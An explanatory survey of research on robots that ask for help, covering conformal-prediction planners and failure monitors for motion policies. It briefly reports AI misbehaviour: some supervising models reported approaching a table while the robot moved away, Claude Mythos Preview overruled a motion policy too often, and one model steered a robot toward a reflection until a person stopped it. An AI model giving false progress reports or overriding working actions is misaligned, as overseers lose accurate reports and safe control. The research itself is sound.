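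KnowNo can narrow its options to one even when an instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen trial, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer without saying which drawer. KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option, so the robot did not ask. The person meant the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. In their test, either drawer was equally likely to be the right one, so the same bias would put the soda in the wrong drawer about half the time.

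### A person who answers correctly

According to the project's web page, *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), the guarantee about tasks depends on the "human truthfully providing help". The researchers assumed this in their experiments. In the sorting task, they simulated a person who liked healthy food and disliked sweets, so the answers were always right.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested how well people choose from such sets. They gave each of 450 paid participants one of three tasks, such as naming the emotion in an online comment, and showed some of them a prediction set. On all three tasks, people who saw the sets were more accurate than people who got no help or a fixed list of three options.

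But the participants still made many mistakes. On the emotion task, the sets contained the right label 91.8% of the time. People who saw them answered correctly 59.1% of the time, less often than the model's first choice alone (67.2%). When the researchers enlarged the average set from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, the participants' accuracy fell to 56.9%. A weaker planner would ask for help more often and offer longer lists, and the longer lists would lead to more wrong answers if robots' helpers behave similarly.

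A robot's owner should find many of its questions easier than these, because people know whether they like avocado but have to interpret the emotion in a stranger's comment. They may be less sure which bowl is safe in a microwave. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against drawing general conclusions from any single experiment, because researchers still do not understand well how people use prediction sets.

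If the person in the kitchen experiment had answered 5% of the questions wrongly, plan success could have fallen from 87% to about 84%, which is below the target. With GPT-3.5, which asked more often, it could have fallen by over 4 points. A helper may also be busy or slow to respond, a problem that robotaxi operators have had.

### Seeing the bowl and moving it

The planner in KnowNo works only from text. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the list of objects includes only one bowl and the instruction seems clear. The planner may then be confident, even though a person looking at the counter would see that the instruction was ambiguous.

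In the sorting task, Ren and colleagues' detector confused dark-coloured toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so they changed the task to keep these from appearing together. For some of the harder kitchen tasks, including the one with the plastic bowl and the microwave, they assumed the objects' locations were known and used scripted movements. The bowl trials therefore did not test whether the robot could find the right bowl or work out how to move it.

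The results directly measure failures of only the last premise, that the movements work. In the simulator, the arm always carried out the chosen step. The sorting arm failed only once in 50 trials with KnowNo, which accounts for the difference between 76% correct plans and 74% completed tasks. Ren and colleagues had put clear tape on some toys, such as the donut and the waffle, so that the arm's suction gripper could hold them.

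The kitchen robot used a learned motion policy for most tasks, and its movements worked about 86% of the time. As a result, although 87% of its plans were right, it completed only 76% of its tasks, below the user's target of 85%. This shortfall is consistent with the mathematics because the fourth premise was false. If movements fail 14% of the time and there are no other errors, the inequality above guarantees a completion rate of only 71%.

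A failed movement can also undermine the first premise. In the calibration sequences for a task with several steps, the robot has always completed each earlier step. If the arm drops an object on the way to a plate, the robot makes its next choice in a situation that those sequences do not cover.

Ren and colleagues say the main limitation of their guarantee is that it does not cover errors in perception and movement, and later researchers have tried to include both in the calibration. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams of robots but still assumes the robots carry out their skills successfully.

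Asking more questions beforehand would not prevent the robot's movements from failing. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* points out that software can check whether a plan is valid before a robot follows it, but whether the task succeeds becomes clear only when the robot acts. KnowNo does not check the result afterwards.

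## After KnowNo: asking for help when the robot must see and move

A robot using KnowNo can ask what it should do, but the answer will not help it make a movement it cannot perform. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) asks for clarification when it does not know what the person meant, and for help with the movement itself when it knows what they want but has no movement that would achieve it.

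### Options that stand for movements

A language model writes KnowNo's options, and nothing ensures that the arm can carry them out. Yuan and colleagues' method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), gets its options from the motion policy instead. The policy's output is partly random, so it can propose different movements for the same camera image. UPS draws ten proposals and uses a world model, a learned model that predicts future camera images, to work out how each would end. Each proposal is too short to show much, so UPS feeds the predicted image back to the policy, gets the next movement, and repeats until the end of a phase such as grasping a cup.

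One VLM then describes each predicted ending in a sentence, for example that the robot puts the cup in the left bin. UPS groups identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". A second VLM, the verifier, gives each option a probability of being what the person asked for. As in KnowNo, conformal prediction sets the lowest probability that an option needs to stay in the prediction set. The set determines what happens next:

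| Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| More than one option | Asks the person what they meant, rewrites the instruction and judges the options again |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks the person to take over the arm |

When a person takes over, the robot records how their movements differ from the policy's and trains a small correction model on the differences. It later applies the corrections to five of its ten proposals. This changes the proposals, so the researchers have to set the threshold again.

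### An unclear instruction or a missing skill

Suppose a table has one bin for clean cups and one for dirty cups, and somebody says "move the cup into a bin". All ten proposals happen to put the cup in the clean bin. A verifier that only compares the proposals with the instruction will probably pick the clean bin, because none of the proposals uses the dirty one.

UPS therefore has the VLM list what the person might have meant before it judges the options. If $\theta$ is a possible meaning, $L$ the instruction and $y$ an option, the probability of the option is

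$$P(y \mid L) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid L)$$

Suppose the VLM gives a probability of 0.6 to "clean bin" and 0.4 to "dirty bin" (all numbers here are invented). If the person meant the clean bin, the movement fits with a probability of 0.9 and "none of the above" with 0.1. If they meant the dirty bin, these probabilities are reversed. Overall, the movement gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and "none of the above" gets 0.42. Both are above a threshold of 0.3, so both stay in the set and the robot asks which bin the person meant. If the person answers "the dirty one", the movement drops to 0.1 and only "none of the above" remains. The verbal answer has cleared up the instruction and shown that the robot lacks the skill, so the robot asks to be taught.

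The method also changes what counts as a correct prediction set. When several options are acceptable, KnowNo needs to keep only one of them. UPS has to keep them all, so its calibration score uses the least probable acceptable option:

$$\kappa = 1 - \min_{t}\ \min_{y \in Y_t^*} P(y \mid x_t)$$

Here $Y_t^*$ contains every acceptable option in phase $t$, and $x_t$ is what the verifier receives. KnowNo's rule let the kitchen robot keep only the top drawer in its set of options and put the soda there without asking. Under the UPS rule, that set would count as an error.

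This makes the robot ask more readily. Two equally good options cannot both have a probability above 0.5, and half of the calibration instructions were ambiguous, so the threshold has to be 0.5 or lower. The same threshold applies to clear instructions, so a wrong option sometimes passes and the robot asks an unnecessary question.

### A cup, a block and a nut

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on a physical arm that put a cup into one of two bins or fitted a block into one of two holes. They also tested it in simulation, where an arm placed a square nut on a peg with the nut's handle facing left or right. They calibrated on 80 instructions for each task and tested on 40, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%.

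These are the results for the cup, with 20 trials for each kind of instruction. Forewarn, an earlier system, also chooses among predicted movements but has no calibrated threshold.

| System | Clear: succeeded | Clear: acted and failed | Clear: called for help | Ambiguous: succeeded | Ambiguous: acted and failed | Ambiguous: called for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion policy alone | 7 | 13 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
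| Forewarn | 16 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| UPS with questions | 17 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| UPS after learning | 18 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing among predictions accounts for most of the gain on clear instructions. Calibration and asking questions helped mainly on ambiguous ones, where the robot acted and failed in 2 trials instead of 8. After learning from the person's corrections, the robot succeeded more often and no longer called for help, but it also acted and failed in 6 of 40 trials instead of 3. These counts are too small to tell whether the increase is real.

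The 85% target counts correct requests for help as well as successes. UPS was right in 36 of 40 cup trials before learning and 34 afterwards, which meets the target. In simulation, it was right in 32 of 40 trials before learning and 33 afterwards, a shortfall small enough to be due to chance. After learning, the simulated robot completed only 27 of the 40 tasks itself.

Yuan and colleagues measured human effort as the share of an attempt's steps that needed a person. They compared UPS with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and steps in, and EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot calls for help when several copies of its policy disagree:

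| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger makes some of its extra requests because copies of a policy can disagree about how to grasp a cup even when every suggestion would work. The measure favors UPS by counting a spoken question as one step, however long the person takes to answer. But it favors HG-DAgger by leaving out the time its supervisor spends watching, which UPS does not require.

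The physical-robot experiment was an easy test of the statistical method because its instructions came from the same lists as the calibration instructions. Only the scenes and the proposed movements were new.

UPS gets closer to the physical outcome than KnowNo because each option stands for a movement the policy has proposed. But its guarantee assumes that the world model predicts the outcome correctly and the VLM describes it correctly. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weaker results with the nut and the block to the world model's difficulty simulating precise contact. If the world model predicts that a block will slide into a hole when it will actually catch on the rim, the verifier can approve the movement with complete confidence. UPS takes a new camera image before each phase, but it does not check the result of the previous phase.

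### Sharpening the planner's probabilities

A planner can also ask fewer questions if its probabilities are better. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) kept KnowNo's conformal step but changed what the language model reads before it. They gave a model 400 tasks with the right options marked and had it explain why those options were right. For a new instruction, their planner retrieves the explanations for the three most similar tasks, reasons about the new case in the same way, and then gives each option a probability.

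Liang and colleagues report that this method led to fewer unnecessary questions than KnowNo while providing the same kind of guarantee. It requires another set of 400 labelled tasks, as large as the calibration set, and more reasoning before each decision.

They also introduced measures that separate useful questions from useless ones. A help rate cannot do this, because a robot should ask when an instruction is ambiguous. The "overask rate" is the share of clear tasks in which the robot asks anyway, and the "overstep rate" is the share of its confident choices that are wrong. The "exact set rate" is how often the robot's options exactly match the acceptable ones. If somebody asks for a soda, offering a Coke, a Sprite and an apple counts as a success under KnowNo's usual measures, even though an apple is not a soda.

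But "success" in these tests means that the prediction set includes what the user wanted, so a robot that understood the request and then dropped the can would still count as successful. Like KnowNo's guarantee, this one covers only the robot's choice of action, not its execution.

### When the model reveals no probabilities

Many leading models, especially closed ones, do not provide the probabilities that KnowNo needs. A developer can ask such a model to state its confidence as a number, and in the UPS experiments this worked better than the verifier's internal scores for the answer letters, which were skewed too strongly towards some options. It worked much less well in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where a robot had to find the objects that an instruction referred to in a cluttered scene. The VLM often gave similar confidence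 to many objects in the same picture, and using its numbers to choose which objects to ask about was hardly better than choosing at random.

Their alternative estimates from the outside how often the model is right. It starts with a collection of labelled pictures and instructions and the VLM's answers to them. For a new request, it finds the cases with the most similar wording and images and counts the model's past hits and misses, giving closer matches more weight. Suppose that in similar cases 20% of the objects were targets, and that the VLM accepted 90% of the targets and 10% of the other objects. When it accepts an object now, the estimated probability that the object is a target is

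$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

The estimate is uncertain if there are few similar cases, and it is close to 0.5 if the model has often been wrong in similar cases. Both are reasons to ask for help, but only a lack of similar cases suggests the situation is unfamiliar to the robot.

The robot can use these estimates in a conformal prediction set or in a planner that weighs the penalty for asking a question. Zhang and colleagues set the planner's rewards at +5 for grasping a target, −5 for grasping something else and −2 for a question. In a simplified case with one object that is the target with probability *p*, grasping it at once earns 10*p* − 5 on average. Asking first earns an average of 5*p* − 2, if the person answers correctly and the robot leaves the object alone after a "no". Asking is therefore better than grasping when *p* is below 0.6, and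 better than ignoring the object when *p* is above 0.4. If the penalty for a wrong grasp were 50 instead, because the object might be a dangerous chemical, the robot should ask at any probability from 0.4 to 0.96.

Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of their system on a physical Fetch robot with instructions such as "pick all medical objects". They compared these with GPT-5.1 making the decisions, either by itself or with their system's object detection and grasping. In all conditions, the model could ask questions and a person answered them reliably. Each method had 70 trials, one for each of seven objects in ten scenes:

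| Method | Wrong object chosen | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, questions by Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 2 |
| Simple cut-off, questions by Qwen2.5-VL | 9 | 2 |
| Simple cut-off, questions by GPT-5.1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 decides, with their detection and grasping | 28 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 decides alone | 26 | 3 |

GPT-5.1 failed mostly because it committed to an interpretation without asking. It did much better when an outside estimate determined when to ask and the model only had to write the question. The second and third versions differed only in the model that wrote the questions, and the third made fewer errors, so a well-chosen question may matter as much as good timing. The evidence is weaker than 70 independent trials would provide, because objects in the same scene are not independent of each other.

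Outside estimates need labelled cases that resemble the robot's surroundings. Labelled cases from a robot dataset did not help the open model Molmo on one set of everyday photographs, though they did little harm. The physical robot relied on labelled cases from public datasets. It chose better in the tests, but the results carry no guarantee because none of the three versions tested on it used a conformal prediction set. Grasping rarely failed in these scenes, so a correct choice usually led to success.

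### Steps in one journey depend on each other

When a robot follows directions through a building, one wrong turn affects everything it sees afterwards. Some applications of conformal prediction nevertheless treat every step in the calibration journeys as a separate example. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) reports that, for a navigation model called DUET, this approach kept the right step in the prediction set only 85.4% of the time when the target was 90%. With a target of 70%, it did so 60.8% of the time, and the sets contained only the model's first choice.

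ENCP gives each journey a single score, taken from its worst step. KnowNo does something similar for a plan with several steps, but ENCP also adjusts for the model's confidence at each step. If $p_t$ is the probability of the right step and $m_t$ the highest probability that the model gives to any step, the journey's score is

$$s = \max_t \frac{1 - p_t}{2 - m_t}$$

The adjustment makes the threshold more lenient when the model is unsure. If calibration gives a threshold of 0.6 and the model's first choice has a probability of 0.95, another option needs at least 0.37 to stay in the set. None can reach that, because the other options share the remaining 0.05. If the first choice has a probability of only 0.40, another option needs at least 0.04.

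With DUET and the 90% target, ENCP kept the right step 96.5% of the time. The average set grew from 2.6 options to 6.7, and if the robot asked whenever it had more than one, it would ask very often. Feliren and colleagues therefore let the set size at which the robot asks vary. In a simulation, an assistant that always knew the right step gave these results:

| When DUET asks | How often it asks | Journeys completed |
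|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 options | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 options | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 option | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The first questions help the most. Each percentage-point increase in how often the robot asks raises success by about 0.9 points up to the second row, 0.5 points between the second and third, and 0.2 points after that. The results don't include a comparison with asking at random, which would also raise success when the assistant is never wrong. Feliren and colleagues also chose the set sizes after seeing the test results, so a real robot might gain less from asking equally often.

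ENCP guarantees that the sets will contain every right step on a chosen share of journeys, if new journeys resemble the calibration journeys. This held almost exactly when the researchers pooled the journeys and split them at random between calibration and testing. When they calibrated in some buildings and tested in others, as would happen with a household robot in a new home, the share of journeys fell below the target in five of six combinations of model and dataset, even though the average share of right steps in the sets stayed above it. The guarantee also doesn't cover journeys on which the robot gets help, because an answer changes where it goes next. The experiments leave out problems such as slipping wheels and closed doors, because the simulator always moves the agent in the direction it chooses.

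### Turning back instead of asking

A robot that is unsure while searching for something can also go back and try elsewhere. In Chen, Zeng and colleagues' *CPNAV* (2026), a small wheeled robot looks for an object such as a chair in a home it has never seen. It uses depth images to find directions free of obstacles, and GPT-5 Nano scores each direction from 0 to 1 for how promising it looks. The robot takes the best untried direction above a conformal threshold. It never asks a person for help, and if no direction reaches the threshold, it returns to an earlier point.

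To calibrate the system, Chen and colleagues ran 500 simulated searches. For each, they looked for the successful path whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score, and used that lowest score for the whole search. With a target of 70%, the resulting threshold was only 0.06, so it removed just the directions that the model considered nearly hopeless. That was still useful, because the number of steps was limited and the robot wasted fewer of them:

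| Test | Searches | Success without threshold | Success with threshold | Distance without | Distance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D, simulated homes | 200 | 81.0% | 86.0% | 35.4 m | 29.2 m |
| MP3D, simulated homes | 200 | 68.5% | 77.0% | 36.4 m | 32.1 m |
| Two real apartments | 24 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 9.0 m | 6.3 m |

The gain in the real apartments comes from four additional successes and could be due to chance. The method makes the robot travel farther instead of asking questions. STRIVE, a rival system that searches differently, travelled only 17.6 m on average in the HM3D homes but succeeded slightly less often.

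CPNav includes a proof that covers reaching the object as well as keeping the right options. If every step of a successful path stays above the threshold, a robot that tries all the remaining directions must eventually follow that path. The proof applies only if such a path exists among the proposed directions, movements work, the robot can always backtrack and has enough steps, and new searches resemble the calibration searches.

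The proof guarantees little in practice, because the robot exceeded both target success rates without any threshold. The targets were 70% in simulation and 55% in the real apartments, and the robot reached 81.0% in the HM3D homes and 66.7% in the apartments. The proof's conditions are also easy to break. When Chen and colleagues narrowed the camera's field of view from 131 to 69 degrees and left the threshold unchanged, success fell to 40.0%, below the 70% target. They also calibrated the threshold for the real apartments in simulation.

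The proof also doesn't cover the decision to stop searching. A separate VLM query determines whether the object is in view, and a mistaken "yes" ends the search before the robot has tried the remaining directions, so the robot can miss the object despite the navigation guarantee.

### Supervising a motion policy

None of these methods corrects a movement while the robot is making it. A general-purpose model can try to do so by checking each action a motion policy proposes. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) tested this with MolmoAct, a motion policy for a simulated arm. The supervising model could accept, change or replace each proposed action, but it had no calibrated threshold and no person to ask.

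On 40 kitchen tasks that suited MolmoAct, every supervising model did worse than MolmoAct alone. Earlier models lost most of MolmoAct's value, while the best newer ones lost much less. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most of the other tests, did worse here than the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

A supervisor that can intervene at every step may ruin many attempts even if it rarely makes mistakes. A single wrong correction can be enough, for example if it makes the arm knock over the plate. If the supervisor had a 1% chance of ruining the attempt at each of 50 actions, it would ruin about 39% of attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

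A model can accept most proposals without judging them well, so Berman and colleagues added three tasks that MolmoAct had never completed in their trials. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as before, which suggests they were not judging the proposals at all. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer. They were better at recognising that an action would fail, but usually could not supply one that worked. Only Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of the new tasks, though each model had only 36 attempts.

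When a supervisor can recognise a bad movement but not correct it, UPS would ask a person to take over. Berman and colleagues did not test adding such requests to their supervisor. Doing so might preserve more of the policy's success on familiar tasks, if the supervisor could call for help without first changing the movement, but every false alarm would take up a person's time. The models they tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less of that success.

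A supervisor's judgment also depends on what it sees. In informal trials, Berman and colleagues had models steer a real four-legged robot towards a table marked with a blue X, while a separate policy controlled its legs. Some older models reported getting closer to the table as the robot walked away from it. When Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table's reflection in a glass door, it steered the robot towards the glass, and a person had to stop the robot.

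## ReViP, SAFE and INSIGHT: motion policies that miss their own failures

The supervising models that Berman and colleagues tested judged a motion policy from the outside. The policy itself usually produces no report on its own success, so the closest thing to one is what the arm does next. If a cup slips from the gripper, the arm may go back for it, which shows that the policy has reacted to the failure, or it may continue to the box and open its empty gripper there, as though the grasp had worked.

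Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "false completion" in *ReViP*. Their definition also covers an arm that stops moving before reaching the goal. The policy never signals that it is done, so they treat the lack of significant further movement as that signal. With a false completion, unlike a false success claim, the person receives no message, so somebody has to be watching to find out.

### A closed gripper with nothing in it

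Many motion policies receive readings from the robot's joints alongside the camera images. Li and colleagues suspected that policies rely too much on these readings and too little on the cameras. To test this, they made the two disagree. They used π0, a motion policy from the company Physical Intelligence, to control a physical arm that had to put a cup in a box. They closed the gripper too early, near the cup, so that the joint readings suggested a successful grasp while the images showed the cup outside the gripper. They then repeated the test with the joint readings replaced by zeros:

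| Input to the policy | Continued to the box | Went back to the cup | Success in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and joint readings | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 70% |
| Images, with joint readings set to zero | 17 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 40% |

The training data may explain this. People had guided the arm through successful attempts only, so a closed gripper nearly always held something. A policy could match those demonstrations by moving to the box whenever the gripper closed, without checking the image.

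Replacing the joint readings with zeros made the arm go back far more often, but it also made many ordinary attempts fail. The zeros may have caused some of these failures by misreporting the arm's position. In LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, the same change lowered π0's success rate only from 94.2% to 90.5%. The joint readings can't explain every false completion, since the arm still continued to the box in 17 trials without them.

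### Dropped butter and swapped cheese

To provoke the problem, Li and colleagues altered eight LIBERO tasks so that repeating a memorised movement would fail. In five, the simulator forces the gripper open after it has been closed for a set time, so the object falls. In two, the butter and the cream cheese swap places. In the last, the bowl and its target plate both start in new positions. Each task keeps its original instruction, and policies get 30 to 50 extra steps to recover from a drop.

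ReViP, their remedy, keeps the joint readings and strengthens the visual side. A separate VLM looks at the scene once per burst of movements and describes the state of the task, for example "Cream cheese is not grasped by the robot arm". The motion policy doesn't read this sentence. Instead, the system converts the VLM's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the image, into two lists of adjustments, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. These change the policy's own features for the image and the instruction, $P$:

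$$\tilde{P} = P + \alpha\,(\gamma \odot P + \beta)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\alpha$ is a learned number that sets the strength of the adjustment. The table shows success rates with a small VLM (3 billion parameters) and a large one (72 billion). It also includes π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs movements as a series of tokens.

| Policy | Dropped object (5 tasks) | Swapped objects (2 tasks) | New layout (1 task) | All 8 tasks |
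|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 37.6% | 15% | 70% | 36% |
| π0-FAST | 36.8% | 40% | 84% | 44% |
| ReViP, small VLM | 62.4% | 37% | 84% | 59% |
| ReViP, large VLM | 65.2% | 39% | 88% | 62% |

ReViP is built on π0 and beats it on all three kinds of change, but it clearly beats π0-FAST only on dropped objects. The VLM's description seems to be responsible for the gain on dropped objects. When the researchers switched the adjustment off by fixing $\alpha$ at 0, success there was 38.6%, about the same as for π0. On the physical arm, ReViP recovered from a dropped cup in 8 of 10 trials and a dropped toy in 7 of 10, compared with 4 and 3 for π0.

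The benchmark scores only whether the robot completed the task, so the results don't show how often false completion occurred or how much ReViP reduced it. ReViP still failed in more than a third of the simulated drops, and it gives no warning when it fails.

### A failure score from inside the policy

A policy's activations may contain signs of a failure even if its movements don't respond to the failure. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs in π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA. When they plotted π0-FAST's activations on LIBERO tasks, failing attempts at different tasks landed in the same region. In one attempt, the activations stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into the region.

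SAFE passes the activations from the policy's last layer to a small network, which produces a failure score. The researchers trained the network on both successful and failed attempts, with one label for each whole attempt. Nobody had to mark when a failure began. Training simply pushes the score up at every step of a failed attempt and down at every step of a successful one. In the simpler of two versions, the score is a running total:

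$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Here $e_\tau$ stands for the activations at step $\tau$, $g$ is the small network, and $\sigma$ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The other version uses a network with a memory of earlier steps and outputs a score between 0 and 1 directly.

The LIBERO simulator ends an attempt as soon as it succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps would look perfect. Gu and colleagues therefore compared scores at the length of the shortest attempt at each task.

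### Early alarms and correct ones

A running total rises even when all goes well, so a fixed cut-off would be too lenient at the start of an attempt or too strict at the end. SAFE uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes with time:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

The first term, $\mu_t$, is the average score of successful attempts at time $t$, and $h_t$ is a margin. Suppose successful attempts average 3 at step 30 and 8 at step 80, with margins of 2 and 3. The thresholds are then 5 and 11, so a score of 7 triggers an alarm at step 30 but not at step 80.

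The user chooses a false alarm rate. If new attempts resemble the calibration attempts, the method guarantees that no more than this share of successful attempts will trigger an alarm at any point. The guarantee does not cover the share of failures that the monitor catches, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet it.

Allowing more false alarms lowers the threshold, so the monitor catches more failures, and catches them earlier, but it also interrupts more attempts that would have succeeded. Gu and colleagues measured this tradeoff by plotting balanced accuracy against the average time of the alarm. They also had people mark when each failed attempt went wrong. In simulation, SAFE could reach high accuracy early in the attempts, possibly before the marked moment. An alarm that early predicts a failure that hasn't happened yet, so a robot that stops because of it will sometimes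 abandon a task it could have finished.

The researchers kept some tasks out of training to see whether the score would carry over. The table gives the AUROC for ranking failed attempts above successful ones, averaged over the simulated tests:

| Monitor | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance from stored attempts, best variant | 0.81 | 0.74 |
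| Uncertainty of the action tokens, best variant | 0.56 | 0.62 |

(The last row covers only the two policies that produce tokens.)

SAFE did much worse on a physical arm. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures at each of 13 tasks, such as closing a door or unfolding a cloth. On new tasks, no monitor had an AUROC above 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers suggest that failures at such varied tasks have less in common. The guarantee on false alarms was also less reliable on new tasks, because the thresholds came from familiar ones. On three of the five test sets, SAFE raised more false alarms on new tasks than the chosen rate allowed.

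### Deciding when to call a person

π0-FAST gives every possible action token a probability before choosing one, and a flat distribution suggests that it is unsure. A common measure of this is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses entropy and three related measures of token uncertainty to decide when a robot should call for help. Entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and about 0.10 if one has 0.98 and the other 0.02. As the table above shows, a single summary of token uncertainty predicts failure poorly. INSIGHT keeps the whole sequence and trains a small transformer to learn which patterns come before trouble.

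Karli and colleagues compared two ways of labelling the training data. In one, an expert looked at each step, meaning one burst of movements, and marked it as needing help if the movement didn't contribute to the task. This is slow and partly subjective. In the other, each attempt had only a label for success or failure, and training had to work out which steps mattered. It did so by combining the scores of the steps, $\ell_t$, into one score for the attempt:

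$$\ell = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_t e^{\lambda \ell_t}$$

With $\lambda$ set to 6, the result is close to the highest score of any step, so a single high-scoring step is enough to mark the whole attempt as a likely failure. For example, scores of 0, 0 and 2 combine to about 2, while their average is only 0.67.

They tested both versions on a physical arm in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as putting corn in a pot. There were 160 attempts in familiar arrangements and 469 with objects that were new or in new positions:

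| Arrangement | Training labels | Steps needing help that it recognised | Failed attempts that it recognised | Flagged attempts that really failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Each step | 78% | 96% | 64% |
| Familiar | Whole attempt | 19% | 73% | 85% |
| Changed | Each step | 43% | 91% | 75% |
| Changed | Whole attempt | 10% | 59% | 85% |

The version with step labels misses fewer failures, but over a third of the attempts it flags in familiar arrangements would have succeeded. In failed attempts, it first called for help at step 5.6 on average, compared with step 7.9 for the version with whole-attempt labels. In successful attempts, it made an average of 0.71 unnecessary calls, compared with 0.12. Whole-attempt labels therefore seem good enough for predicting that an attempt will fail, but poor for identifying when a person should step in.

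Karli and colleagues set a conformal threshold on entropy alone to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. It triggered at least one request for help in every attempt, including all the successful ones.

These results measure how well the calls for help match the labels. Nobody answered the calls, so the experiment doesn't show how many attempts a person could have saved. The method also works only for policies that produce tokens, so it can't be used with π0.

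### Clutter, lighting and rewording

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested how SAFE copes when conditions differ from those in its training and calibration. Their physical tests included clutter, new lighting, new objects and tasks, and different starting positions for the robot. They scored the monitors by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of alarms that are right. The values below are averages over false alarm settings from 10% to 90%:

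| Monitor | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

On the physical arm, SAFE had a lower F1 score than a rule that calls every attempt a failure. F1 favours that rule, because about 60% of the physical attempts failed and F1 gives no credit for recognising successes. But SAFE also missed many failures. With π0 at the 10% setting, its F1 was only 0.17, which implies it caught roughly a tenth of them.

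SAFECAST keeps SAFE's method but adds more varied attempts to the training and calibration sets. Rajaprakash and colleagues collected these by running the policies again with extra objects in the scene and with reworded instructions. F1 rose in all four tests, though with π0 on the physical arm it stayed well below the score for always predicting failure. In simulation, adding changes of lighting, table colour and grammar generally gave worse results than extra objects and simple paraphrases alone. The researchers note that the new data do not restore the conformal guarantee when conditions change in other ways.

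When the instruction was reworded to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, the π0 policy's success rate fell from above 90% to the 50s. Rajaprakash and colleagues suspect that the policy often ignored the negation and performed the movement it had learned. Training the monitor on such attempts did not generally make it better at detecting failures.

### Unusual is not the same as failed

SAFE learns from examples of failure. A monitor can instead learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, took this approach. They describe the policy's activations in demonstrations and successful attempts by their average, $\mu$, and their usual pattern of variation, $\Sigma$. The monitor then measures how far the current activations, $z$, are from normal:

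$$U(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large only if it is large compared with the normal variation in that direction. If the distance passes a threshold, the robot pauses. Learning what is normal requires no failures, although Lyu and colleagues used some to choose the threshold. They applied it to 600 simulated attempts by π0:

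| Outcome | Flagged as unusual | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 3 | 338 |
| Failed | 156 | 103 |

The monitor's alarms were almost always right, and it flagged all 65 attempts in which the robot reached an unsafe state. But it missed 103 of the 259 failures, or 40%, because they didn't look unusual enough to trigger an alarm. The cup experiment suggests how that can happen. When the gripper closes on nothing and the arm then follows its normal path to the box, the joint readings may look much like those of a success.

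A policy can also succeed when conditions change. In the simulated tests for *SAFECAST*, π0 succeeded in 1,546 of 2,406 attempts (64.3%) under changed conditions. A red tabletop, for example, changes every camera image but leaves the bowl just as easy to pick up. A monitor that treated every change as a failure would have stopped all 1,546 successful attempts. SentryVLA raised only three false alarms, but it was tested in scenes like those it had learned from. It would probably raise more in changed ones.

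Learning from failures does not fully solve the problem either. Lyu and colleagues compared their monitor with SAFE on four sets of LIBERO tasks, using tasks that neither monitor had seen. These are the AUROC values, with SAFE in its running-total version:

| Set of tasks | SAFE | SentryVLA's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Different positions | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Different goals | 0.63 | 0.60 |
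| Long tasks | 0.68 | 0.71 |

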